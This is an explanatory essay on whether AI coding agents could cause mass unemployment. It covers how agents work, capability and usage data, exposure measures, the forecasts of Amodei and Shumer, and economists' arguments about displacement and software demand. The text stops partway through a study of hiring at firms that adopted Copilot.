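# Could AI coding agents cause mass unemployment? The argument and the evidence so far

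## Coding agents and the measures of job loss

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task over many steps, running tools and checking results, while a person directs or reviews the work. Prominent examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Some AI company leaders and commentators argue that such agents will cause mass unemployment by removing first software jobs and then office jobs in general, faster than workers can find new ones. Here, mass unemployment means an unemployment rate of ten per cent or more across a whole economy. An occupation can shrink badly without unemployment coming close to that level.

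### How a coding agent works

The language model in a coding agent can only produce text. An ordinary program turns it into an agent by giving it a list of tools and scanning its output for requests to use them, which engineers call tool calls. When the model writes a request to open a file or run a command, the program carries it out and returns the result as more text. The model then writes its next request.

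Suppose a developer tells a coding agent that an online shop is charging Norwegian customers the wrong sales tax. The agent searches the project for the files that deal with tax, reads them and drafts a plan. It edits the code, perhaps in several places, and runs the project's tests, small programs that check whether the software still behaves as it should. If a test fails, the error message goes back to the model, which revises the edit and runs the tests again. It repeats this until the tests pass or the agent gives up. The agent then hands over the change for a person to accept, correct or reject.

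A coding assistant does much less of this. GitHub released Copilot in 2021, and it was the first such tool that most software engineers used in their daily work. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) describes how the developer wrote code, the model suggested the next line or function, and the developer accepted or rejected the suggestion. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and let programmers ask questions in a chat window and paste back the answers. In 2023, a person using either assistant still had to run the code, find out what broke and decide what to try next.

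Cognition, a start-up, demonstrated an agent called Devin in March 2024, but Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, date the arrival of coding agents to February 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview early that year. Studies whose data end in 2024 therefore cover assistants rather than agents.

The performance of coding agents has depended on the software around the model as well as on the model itself. SWE-bench is a test built from 2,294 real problem reports in twelve open-source projects, and in October 2023 no system could resolve more than about 2 per cent of them. Princeton researchers then raised the rate to 12.5 per cent with the same model by giving it better commands for finding, editing and testing code. By April 2026, Bhati reports, the leading agent resolved 78.4 per cent of a filtered version of the test.

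### How much people use agents, and what agents can do

The best public data series on the spread of agents comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of AI models from many companies. The series counts tokens, the short words or pieces of longer words that language models read and write. Providers generally charge by the token. OpenRouter handles about 2 per cent of the world's token use.

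In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) counted a token as agentic if it belonged to a response that ended in a tool call. By that definition, agents accounted for 0.3 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025, 8.5 per cent in September 2025 and 76.8 per cent in the first 27 days of September 2026. OpenRouter's total grew from 21 trillion tokens a month to 483 trillion between September 2025 and September 2026, so the number of agentic tokens grew about two hundredfold. The agentic share barely changed between June and September 2025, but it rose in every month after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September.

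These figures overstate how much ordinary work has moved to agents, because agents use more tokens per request. In a sample from the summer and autumn of 2026, the average coding request used about 61,000 tokens, compared with about 9,500 for the average request outside coding and agent tasks. Agents' three-quarters share of tokens therefore corresponds to a much smaller share of requests. Only a third of the sampled tokens went to coding, and another third went to other agent tasks, such as running a workflow. Usage on a service for people who choose among hundreds of models is also unlikely to resemble usage in the average office.

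The usual measure of capability is the time horizon, from the evaluation nonprofit METR. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and estimates the task length, measured in human hours, at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

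METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), when leading models managed around 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 was about seven months. Counting only from 2023, Malo and colleagues put the doubling time at about 129 days, a little over four months. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe progress as still rapid and increasingly hard to measure.

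The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their current length. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. The confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test contained so few long tasks, and METR has since added longer ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by an independent analyst under the pseudonym ErnestScribbler (2026), reworks the human timings behind the measure and finds that the doubling time moves by less than 10 per cent in every variant. A systematic error in those timings could still shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are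 tenfold increases. Some of the early progress should therefore be discounted more than recent progress.

Even an eight-hour time horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times used to calculate the horizon come from people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who knows it. The tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most paid work lacks, and agents do markedly worse when people judge the result as a whole. In one looser task in METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

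### How statisticians count lost jobs

Employment is a stock, the number of people in work at a given time. Hires add to it, and separations (workers leaving an employer by dismissal, resignation or retirement) subtract from it. The official unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job, are available for one and have recently looked. Someone who gives up looking and goes back to university drops out of the calculation.

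Companies such as Lightcast collect job postings from employers' websites and job boards. Postings are the earliest of these indicators and can fall months before employment does. They are also the least precise, because an employer may fill several jobs from one posting, or none.

Another difficulty is that monthly American figures for programmers have to come from the government's household survey, because its larger and steadier survey of employers' payrolls sorts workers by industry. Crane and Soto (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, note in *AI and Coder Employment* that total employment grew by 0.3 per cent in the household survey and 1.2 per cent in the payroll survey between March 2023 and March 2024. Without a correction, that gap would make employment growth in many occupations appear to slow just after ChatGPT arrived. Crane and Soto therefore multiply each occupation's share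 of employment in the household survey by the payroll total. The household survey also has no data for October 2025.

Displacement is the loss of human work to machines, and it can happen without dismissals. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* lists 121,200 programmers in 2024 and projects about 5,500 openings a year over the following decade, all from people changing occupation or leaving the labour force. If employers stopped filling those openings, the occupation would lose 5,500 people a year on top of the decline already projected. Without any dismissals, it would shrink by more than a fifth in five years.

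A hiring freeze for programmers might barely change the unemployment rate. A programmer who retires has left the labour force, and one who becomes a manager still has a job. The loss falls on the graduate who would have filled the vacancy. She may find other work, perhaps worse paid, or stay in education, and she doesn't count as unemployed in either case. If she looks for work and finds none, she still won't be counted as an unemployed programmer, because official statistics classify the unemployed by their last job and she has never had one. A freeze in one occupation therefore shows up first in hiring and in the age of the workforce. It shows up in the national unemployment rate only if enough other employers stop hiring too.

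The same effect can occur in growing occupations. About 82 per cent of yearly openings for software developers are to replace people who leave, according to Wagedex, a website that republishes the official projections.

### What an exposure score measures

Nobody records which jobs AI has taken, so researchers rank occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or already helps with, and compare changes in employment between the most and least exposed occupations. Nearly all of them start from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks of about a thousand occupations, but their methods differ after that.

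One method has human or machine raters judge which tasks AI could do or speed up. In the most influential version, from 2024, Eloundou and colleagues had OpenAI's model GPT-4 do the rating and checked that its ratings broadly matched people's. Crane and Soto point out that GPT-4's training data stopped in September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the model had little information about the technology it was rating beyond what the researchers gave it.

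The other method uses records of what people do with AI. For Anthropic's Economic Index, a model reads users' conversations with Claude and matches each to the nearest O*NET task. In the first release, from February 2025, tasks from computer and mathematical occupations accounted for more than a third of the queries, though 3.4 per cent of the workforce held those jobs. These records cannot show what AI will be able to do next year, and the results depend on which company's records are used and which customers they cover. The first release left out Anthropic's business customers, and in a separate count only 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT prompts concerned programming.

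Crane and Soto compare the two methods of ranking occupations by exposure to AI. Each method's most exposed group holds about a fifth of American jobs, but the two groups share only about half of those jobs. The difference hardly affects findings about software, since both methods place more than 98 per cent of coding jobs in the top group. But a finding about office work in general may hold under one ranking and not the other.

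Neither score measures displacement. A developer can be highly exposed and still fully employed if AI writes half her code and she ships twice as much software. Researchers try to separate automation use, in which AI does a task in a person's place, from complementary use, in which it helps the person do the task. But even a task that AI takes over entirely is usually one of many in a job. Both scores also describe the technology before agents became common. Borri and colleagues address this by inferring each firm's exposure from how its share price moves with the growth of agentic tokens, and they find slower growth in job postings at the more exposed firms.

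### Programmers and developers

US statistics divide the people who make software into two main occupations, and quoting figures for only one can mislead. Computer programmers write, modify and test code, mostly from other people's designs. Software developers work out what users need, design the software and see to its maintenance, and many also write code. The table compares the programmers' profile with the developer figures from the same round of official projections, which are reproduced in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. The last row comes from Crane and Soto.

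| | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| US jobs, 2024 | 121,200 | 1,693,800 |
| Projected jobs, 2034 | 113,900 | 1,961,400 |
| Projected change | −6% | +16% |
| Share of employment in the household survey, 2022 | 0.29% | 1.37% |

Headlines about vanishing programmers may be accurate, but programmers are a much smaller occupation than software developers. The official projections, which rest mainly on employers' reports, count fourteen developers for each programmer, while the household survey, in which people describe their own jobs, counts fewer than five. Some of the decline in programmers is also relabelling, since the Bureau expects developers to take over part of the more skilled programming work.

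The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises these forecasts. Its August 2026 profile, *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, projects 10 per cent growth in developer jobs between 2025 and 2035, down from 16 per cent in the previous round but still well above the 3 per cent for all occupations.

Crane and Soto group together every occupation in which programming is an important skill. The O*NET task list for developers emphasizes design and client meetings, so developers got a low estimated score for coding, but the two economists included them anyway because of how developers describe their own duties. The resulting group of "coders", which also includes database administrators, web developers and some scientists, made up about 3.7 per cent of American employment in 2022. If all of them lost their jobs, kept looking for work and found none, the national unemployment rate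 would rise by less than four percentage points, so mass unemployment would require job losses far outside software.

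## The argument that coding agents will cause mass unemployment

Too few people work in software for job losses there to cause mass unemployment, so the argument depends on the losses spreading to other occupations. The forecasters believe that programming is the first kind of office work AI learned to do well, and that AI can use it to automate the rest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Matt Shumer, who runs the AI start-up OthersideAI, have made this argument most fully in public.

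### The six premises

At its strongest, the argument runs as follows.

1. Agents can do most of the work in a software job. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, reported in January 2026 that AI had gone in two years from struggling with a single line of code to writing nearly all the code of some Anthropic engineers. But writing code is only part of the job. Agents must also work out what users need and fit their changes into systems that other people maintain, reliably enough that checking the work takes less time than doing it.

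2. Agents cost less than people. The cost of an agent is the price of its tokens plus the wages of whoever instructs it and repairs its mistakes. That total has to stay below a person's pay even after pay falls, because people who lose their jobs may accept less. The standard objection is comparative advantage. Suppose an agent is a hundred times as productive as a person at coding but only twice as productive at answering the phone. A firm with limited computing power should spend all of it on coding and leave the phone to the person. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive, even the small cost of dealing with a person could outweigh what the person adds. The protection also disappears if the firm can buy extra computing for less than the person needs to live on. In the comments under *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one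 reader argues along these lines. Another answers that perfect substitution is a very big "if": chess engines are cheaper and stronger than the best human players, who still have jobs.

3. Firms use the saving to cut staff. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which reports an interview with Amodei, describes employers who first stop opening new positions, then stop refilling old ones and finally replace people with agents. Axios itself already asked managers to explain why AI couldn't do a job before it approved a hire. The premise fails if most firms keep their staff and produce more. Competition may limit that choice: in its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) argues that a firm that slows its job cuts alone gives up its market to rivals that don't. Some firms may also cut too early. According to Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025), some companies that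 had bet on AI were already backtracking.

4. Coding is the first case of a general ability at office work. Amodei calls AI "a general labor substitute for humans", and Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, calls it "a general substitute for cognitive work". For this to be true, whatever made AI good at code has to carry over to work that is harder to check. A program can pass or fail its tests within seconds, whereas a legal strategy may take years to fail. Amodei's answer is that AI companies look for each model's weaknesses, collect tasks that expose them and train the next model on those tasks, often within months.

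5. Software written by agents automates other jobs. A small wholesaler that could never afford a custom program to match invoices with deliveries can now have one, and may then need fewer clerks. AI doesn't have to understand the wholesale trade for this to happen. The clerks' work only has to be regular enough for a program to handle. Crane and Soto think that large-scale automation of this kind, along with new businesses, will probably matter more in the long run than the direct effect on coders, though both take time to develop. Meanwhile somebody has to specify and maintain all those programs, so developer jobs could grow while clerical jobs disappear.

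6. AI improves faster than people can retrain. Shumer writes that whatever people retrain for, AI is getting better at that too. For unemployment to last, AI has to reach the next occupation before the worker does, or soon after. Amodei concedes that speed alone would make the transition more painful without preventing a recovery. The breadth of AI's abilities worries him more. A graduate who found no job in finance could once turn to consulting or law, which call for similar abilities, but AI may disrupt all three at once.

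If coding agents are capable and cheap, and firms respond by cutting staff, software employment shrinks. Mass unemployment follows only if the same thing happens across office work before people who lose their jobs can find new ones.

### What Amodei has forecast

Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. He thought it very possible that the economy would grow by 10 per cent a year while a fifth of people had no job.

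In his January 2026 essay he repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs, but left out the unemployment figure and added that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. He also explained why he doubts that employment will recover as it usually does, using farming to show the usual pattern. Better ploughs made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole parts of the job, and farmers did more of what was left. If machines do 90 per cent of a job, a worker can do ten times as much of the other 10 per cent. Eventually combine harvesters and tractors did almost everything, farm employment collapsed, and people moved to factories and later to offices.

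Amodei doubts that last step would happen with AI, because AI would also be good at the new jobs. He also fears that AI is moving up the range of human ability, having gone from a mediocre coder to a very strong one. It would then overtake people of lower intellectual ability first, in every occupation, and retraining can't do much about that. These people could form what he calls an "underclass", without work or on very low pay.

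He expects slow adoption only to delay job losses, since start-ups with few employees can take business from large firms that adopt AI late. Physical work may be safe until AI speeds up robotics. He is less certain about work that depends on human contact, but notes that many people find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist.

Amodei sounded more hopeful in May 2026, on stage with JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that he said that when AI automates 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". He was drawing on the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient. But he also warned that AI was moving faster than earlier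 technologies had. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and enduring job loss whatever anyone did, and that this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology".

Lichtenberg treats the May remark as a change of story, and suggests that either Amodei had updated his view or the earlier talk of a "bloodbath" had become politically damaging. But the emphasis changed much more than the argument. The January essay already included the expanding 10 per cent, as the middle stage of the farming story. It protects workers as long as AI does some part of the job badly. The June warning is about what happens when no such part remains.

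*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 essay by Anthropic's Peter McCrory, who had seen no significant impact of AI on the American labour market so far. He also didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. The unemployment rate was 4.2 per cent in June. Amodei's five years run until May 2030, so none of this refutes him. But if McCrory is right about the coming year, unemployment would then have to more than double in under three years to reach even the bottom of Amodei's range.

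### Shumer's essay and Cherny's prediction

Shumer published his essay in February 2026, and Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* says more than 70 million people have read it. Shumer describes telling AI to build an app, leaving his computer for four hours and returning to a finished app that the AI had tested by clicking through it. He expects lawyers, accountants, doctors and analysts to have the same experience soon, and cites AI developers who say it will take one to five years. He compares the present to February 2020, just before Covid changed daily life.

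Shumer's evidence is mostly his own experience and that of people he knows. A founder who builds new apps is also a favourable case, since it is harder to change old software that thousands of customers depend on. Pavón objects to the comparison with Covid because a virus doesn't have to wait for regulators, purchasing departments or liability rules. Shumer partly agrees, and lists licensed professions and heavily regulated industries among those that AI will take longer to displace. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing…*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) call his essay irresponsible but accept that AI can complete long and complex tasks at record speed. They disagree with him about what this means for jobs.

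Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said on a podcast in February 2026 that everyone would be coding by the end of the year and that "the title software engineer is going to start to go away", replaced by "builder". The headline on Munis (2026), *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'*, presented this as the possible extinction of software engineers within the year. Cherny's own account was milder. He hadn't edited a line of code by hand since November, but he still checked what Claude wrote. That same month, in a remark quoted by Willison (2026), he explained that Anthropic was still hiring developers because somebody has to prompt the Claudes, talk to customers and decide what to build. He added that great engineers are "more important than ever".

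Cherny repeated the prediction about the job title some months later, in an interview with the technology newsletter Platformer. Employers were still using the title in early December 2026, and the latest official projections, from August, show developer jobs growing over the next decade. Fortune (2026) reports that his own team now hires mostly generalists, which is part of what he described. But "start to go away" is too vague to test, and a change of job title would not by itself mean that anyone had lost their job.

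### Commercial interest

Critics see these forecasts as a sales pitch. *The billion-dollar justification* (Stout, 2026) argues that AI companies have raised billions of dollars without the returns to match. Stout says a promise to eliminate half of entry-level jobs might justify that spending, while a promise to make people 20 per cent faster won't. He also notes that companies forecasting the end of software engineering are still hiring thousands of engineers. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Stout has a commercial interest too, since he runs another AI company, webAI, and recommends user-controlled AI over large central systems.

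Amodei replies that he is arguing against his own interest. In the Axios interview he suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys* (Huamani, 2026) describes Anthropic's own proposal, made in June 2026. That month, Amodei wrote that he had issued his warnings so that governments and companies could prepare, and he rejected the label "prophet of doom".

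The tax is weak evidence of sincerity, because 3 per cent would be a small cost to a company whose products had replaced half of all entry-level office workers. Stout's point about hiring is weak too, because AI companies are growing quickly and would probably hire engineers even if agents were reducing the number that other firms need. Forecasts of job loss can bring regulation and public anger as well as investment, so AI companies also have commercial reasons to avoid making them.

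### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Economists make a more careful version of the argument by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's framework, automation affects the demand for labour in three ways. The displacement effect is the loss of tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect raises demand for labour, because automation makes output cheaper, customers buy more of it, and firms need more people for the remaining tasks. The reinstatement effect is the appearance of new tasks that people do better than machines.

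The size of the cost saving decides much of the outcome. Suppose people do tasks that account for 60 per cent of all production costs, and AI takes over tasks worth 6 per cent, a tenth of people's work. Suppose also that businesses keep spending the same share of their costs on each task, however cheap it becomes. If AI does its tasks *c* times more cheaply than people did, then:

- output is multiplied by c^0.06;
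- total pay, measured by what it can buy, is multiplied by 0.9 × c^0.06.

If AI is only 20 per cent cheaper than people (*c* = 1.25), output rises by little more than 1 per cent and total pay falls by about 9 per cent. If AI is ten times cheaper, output rises by about 15 per cent and total pay rises by 3 per cent. Total pay is unchanged when AI is a little under six times cheaper. Workers as a group are therefore worse off with a mediocre technology, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so", than with an excellent one that takes over the same tasks.

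New tasks worth another 6 per cent of costs would cancel the displacement in this example. Displacement outweighs the other two effects when AI is barely cheaper than people, when customers buy little more as prices fall, or when AI takes over new tasks about as fast as they appear. Amodei's argument depends mainly on AI taking over the new tasks, and economists have little evidence about that. In his March lecture slides, *LAIbor Economics*, Autor (2026) includes among the open questions how many new tasks AI will create, how quickly, and for which skills.

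*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) analyzes the extreme case in which AI can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, the economy automates every task essential to growth, though some inessential work may remain for people. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Even in this case, people could keep working, though their pay might be very low.

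Lower demand for labour causes unemployment when pay doesn't fall far enough, or fast enough, for employers to hire everyone who wants work. A legal minimum wage can keep pay from falling, and so can workers who hold out for more, such as a dismissed lawyer who spends a year looking for something close to her old salary. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the theory of comparative advantage may show that some jobs will survive, but not how many or what they will pay. *What will remain for people to do* gives two further reasons why some work would survive: customers may prefer that a person does it, and society may insist on human judgement in moral decisions. Neither reason shows that there would be enough such work for nearly everyone.

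### How many jobs it would take

The United States has a labour force of about 170 million people, of whom about 7 million were unemployed in June, a rate of 4.2 per cent. The table applies Crane and Soto's 2022 employment shares to those totals. It assumes that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for work and doesn't find any.

| Jobs lost | Share of all jobs | People | Resulting unemployment rate |
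|---|---|---|---|
| All programmers and software developers | 1.7% | 2.7 million | 5.8% |
| All coding-intensive jobs | 3.7% | 6.0 million | 7.7% |
| Enough for 10% unemployment | 6.1% | 9.9 million | 10% |
| Enough for 20% unemployment | 16.5% | 26.9 million | 20% |

Even if every coder in the country lost their job, almost 4 million other people would have to lose theirs before unemployment reached 10 per cent. The number would be higher because some people would stop looking for work and no longer be counted as unemployed. If a third of those who lost their jobs did so, it would take about 14 million lost jobs in total to reach 10 per cent unemployment.

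The same arithmetic can be used to check Amodei's forecast. If AI eliminated half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, those jobs would have to make up about 12 per cent of American employment for unemployment to reach 10 per cent, and a third for it to reach 20 per cent. A share of 12 per cent is plausible, but a third is not, because white-collar jobs of every kind are roughly three-fifths of employment and more than half of them would have to be entry-level. Unemployment could therefore reach the top of Amodei's range only if AI also displaced many experienced workers or the first losses caused others.

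The rise in unemployment depends on how quickly jobs are lost as well as how many. Suppose 9.9 million people lose their jobs at an even pace over five years, or about 165,000 a month, and each finds work after six months. About a million of them are looking for work at any one time, which adds 0.6 points to the unemployment rate. If the same losses come within a single year, about 5 million are looking at once and the rate reaches about 7 per cent. It reaches 10 per cent only if they take a year or more to find work, so forecasts of double-digit unemployment depend on long job searches as well as large job losses.

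### If laid-off professionals stop spending

In another version of the argument, AI directly displaces fewer workers. Professionals are well paid and spend much of their income on restaurants, builders, childcare and holidays. If they lose their jobs and cut back, the people who sell to them lose work too. If every coding-intensive job disappeared, and every three of those losses led to two more elsewhere, unemployment would reach 10 per cent even if AI directly displaced no one outside coding.

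Whether total spending falls depends on who receives the saved wages and how much of them they spend. If a firm replaces an engineer who earned $150,000 with agents that cost $30,000, the other $120,000 goes to its owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. If they spend as much of it as the engineer would have, jobs move from one business to another and total demand does not fall. If most of it goes to wealthy shareholders who save it, demand falls. A forecast of falling demand differs from Amodei's scenario of 10 per cent growth, in which total spending would rise quickly.

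It is also the version that governments know best how to counter, because a fall in spending is a familiar cause of recessions. Central banks can cut interest rates, and governments can replace some of the lost income. Anthropic's framework recommends that the United States extend unemployment insurance automatically when unemployment is high. It cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic, which found that longer benefits helped families keep up essential spending and did little to discourage them from looking for work. The payments may come late, since many states still run the scheme on old computer systems and took months to set up the pandemic extensions. They also go only to people who have lost a job, so the framework proposes a separate monthly payment for graduates who have never been hired, after a period of documented job search.

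## The argument that software demand and human judgement will preserve jobs

There are two arguments that software jobs could survive even if agents write nearly all code. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026), a Boston University economist who has studied two centuries of automation in textiles, steel and cars, argues that people find so many new uses for cheaper software that employers need more developers. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, published by AI as Normal Technology in June 2026, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that writing code was never the main part of the job. They expect people to keep deciding what software should do and taking responsibility for whether it works.

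The arguments from software demand and human judgement depend on each other. If customers already have all the software they want, faster development means fewer developers, even if people still make every important decision. And if AI can do the whole job, extra demand for software leads to more agents rather than more people. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), automation adds jobs to an occupation when customers respond strongly to lower prices and technology is a poor substitute for the workers.

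### When cheaper software creates jobs

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the condition under which better technology adds jobs in the industry that uses it. Call output per developer A. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose that developers' pay is the only cost of software, that pay doesn't change, and that competition forces firms to pass every saving on to customers. Then:

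- the price of a unit of software is the wage divided by A, so it falls as A rises;
- the quantity that customers buy grows in proportion to A^e;
- the number of developers is that quantity divided by A, so it changes in proportion to A^(e−1).

Developer jobs grow if the elasticity of demand for software, e, is greater than 1 and shrink if it is less. If AI raises output per developer by 50 per cent, the number of jobs is multiplied by 1.5^(e − 1). That means 22 per cent more jobs if e is 1.5 and 18 per cent fewer if e is 0.5.

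The condition is stricter once software has other costs, such as servers, sales staff and the tokens that agents use. If developers' pay is 60 per cent of the cost and the other costs per unit stay the same, a 50 per cent productivity gain cuts the price by only 20 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 40 per cent more software, but producing it takes 7 per cent fewer developers. Developer jobs grow only if the elasticity exceeds about 1.8. The table gives the change in developer jobs for a 50 per cent productivity gain and for a tenfold gain.

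| Output per developer | Elasticity of demand | Pay is the whole cost | Pay is 60% of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 50% | 0.5 | −18% | −25% |
| Up 50% | 1.5 | +22% | −7% |
| Tenfold | 0.5 | −68% | −85% |
| Tenfold | 1.5 | +216% | −68% |

If developers' pay is 60 per cent of the cost of software, higher productivity can cut the price by at most 60 per cent. Demand therefore levels off, while the number of developers needed for each unit of software keeps falling. So an elasticity of demand high enough to protect jobs from a small productivity gain may be too low to protect them from a large one. With an elasticity of 2, a 50 per cent gain increases jobs by 4 per cent, but a tenfold gain removes more than half of them.

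These calculations could be wrong in either direction. AI may cut the other costs too, which would help jobs. But firms with few competitors may keep the saving as profit, so prices would barely fall and customers would have little reason to buy more.

Most software engineers work for companies that don't sell software, so there is no sale price to fall. But the same reasoning applies to the projects that an insurer or a hospital would like its own developers to do. A project goes ahead if it is worth more than it costs, so more projects go ahead when development gets cheaper.

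### Do Bessen's figures fit together?

Bessen reports that the United States had 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, a record, and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. He measures productivity as inflation-adjusted software output per developer. Productivity grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, while output grew by about 9.3 per cent a year. Because output grew faster than productivity, the number of developers had to rise.

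Bessen doesn't say which period the 9.3 per cent annual growth in output covers. From 2003 to 2025, that rate would multiply output by seven. Productivity rose about 2.5-fold, so the number of developers would have grown about 2.8-fold. From 2022 to 2025, the same rate would raise output by 31 per cent. With productivity up 19 per cent, that would account for only about 200,000 more developers. To account for 400,000, output would have had to grow by about 12 per cent a year. The 9.3 per cent must therefore be the average since 2003, which makes the figures consistent.

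The elasticity of demand still can't be worked out from these figures. Software output has grown partly because software became cheaper, but also because people became richer and because smartphones and cloud computing created new uses for it. If falling prices caused all the growth since 2003, and prices fell in step with productivity, the elasticity is about 2.2. If output would have grown by 5 per cent a year at unchanged prices, the elasticity is about 1, and productivity gains account for none of the growth in developer jobs.

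The count of developers is also uncertain. The 2.5 million figure matches the household survey much better than the 1.7 million in the official projections. Some of the extra 400,000 developers may be people who used to call themselves programmers. AI could also be doing some harm even if the total is rising. The Federal Reserve study by Crane and Soto finds that coding jobs have grown more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before it.

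Bessen argues that AI will affect jobs as earlier tools did. Cloud computing, automated testing and open-source code helped to raise output per developer by 150 per cent after 2003, and jobs multiplied. He sees no reason why "a mere 50 percent improvement" from AI should reduce them. But the earlier gain took 22 years, which gave customers time to discover what they wanted, and Amodei expects a much larger gain within a few years. Bessen's history is a good guide to the effects of a 50 per cent improvement, but not of a tenfold one.

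### Why cloth stopped creating jobs

Bessen himself warns that the pattern can end. During the nineteenth century, labour productivity in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as many workers. By the middle of the twentieth century people already had plenty of clothes, and cheaper cloth no longer increased sales much. Mills that wove broad fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports took some of those jobs, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

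Bessen's explanation is that buyers value some uses of a product more than others. A first set of clothes is worth a high price, while curtains are worth buying only when cloth is cheap. Suppose the values of different uses of cloth are spread evenly from nothing to $100 a roll. At $80 a roll, customers buy cloth for a fifth of those uses. If mills become 25 per cent more productive and the price drops to $64, customers buy for 36 per cent of the uses, so sales rise by 80 per cent and employment by 44 per cent. At $20, customers buy for 80 per cent of the uses. The same 25 per cent improvement lowers the price to $16 and raises sales by only 5 per cent, so employment falls by 16 per cent. Bessen shows that several common distributions of value give the same pattern, in which employment rises until the price falls below a threshold and then declines.

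Nobody knows where software stands on that curve. Silicon Canals reports that economists have no data on how demand for software engineering responds to price, like the scanner data they have for supermarket goods. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) also treats whether cheaper production will expand demand enough as an open empirical question.

Narayanan and Kapoor think software is far from the threshold. Mechanization destroyed farm jobs because people can eat only so much, but the two see no similar limit on demand for code. A modern car runs about a hundred million lines of it, and people are building small, single-use tools that nobody would once have paid for. A software developer who commented on AI as Normal Technology adds that customers keep raising their standards. Colleagues complain that his company's product search has got worse. It works as well as ever, but they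 now expect every search engine to understand what they mean.

The evidence from consumer apps is less encouraging. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that developers published more apps as AI tools improved, but people didn't spend more time using apps. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumer apps compete for limited attention, whereas businesses still have many processes that software could handle. This is plausible, and it means the forecast for jobs depends mainly on business software.

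### Hiring at firms that adopted Copilot

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) is the best test of the demand argument inside firms. Raymond and Dillon studied 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code with GitHub, using data up to June 2025. They compared firms that had just reviewed their GitHub contract with firms still waiting for a review. Each firm's review schedule was set before Copilot existed, and buying Copilot is easier during a review, when lawyers, security staff and purchasing staff are already involved. Comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't would have been misleading, because the early buyers were already hiring more.

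A year later, among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, technical hiring was 29 per cent lower, at 39 hires a quarter instead of about 55. The fall was concentrated in junior jobs that consisted mostly of coding. Firms didn't lose or dismiss more staff than before, and the total number of technical workers didn't detectably change. Sixteen fewer hires a quarter is small relative to an average workforce of 8,000.

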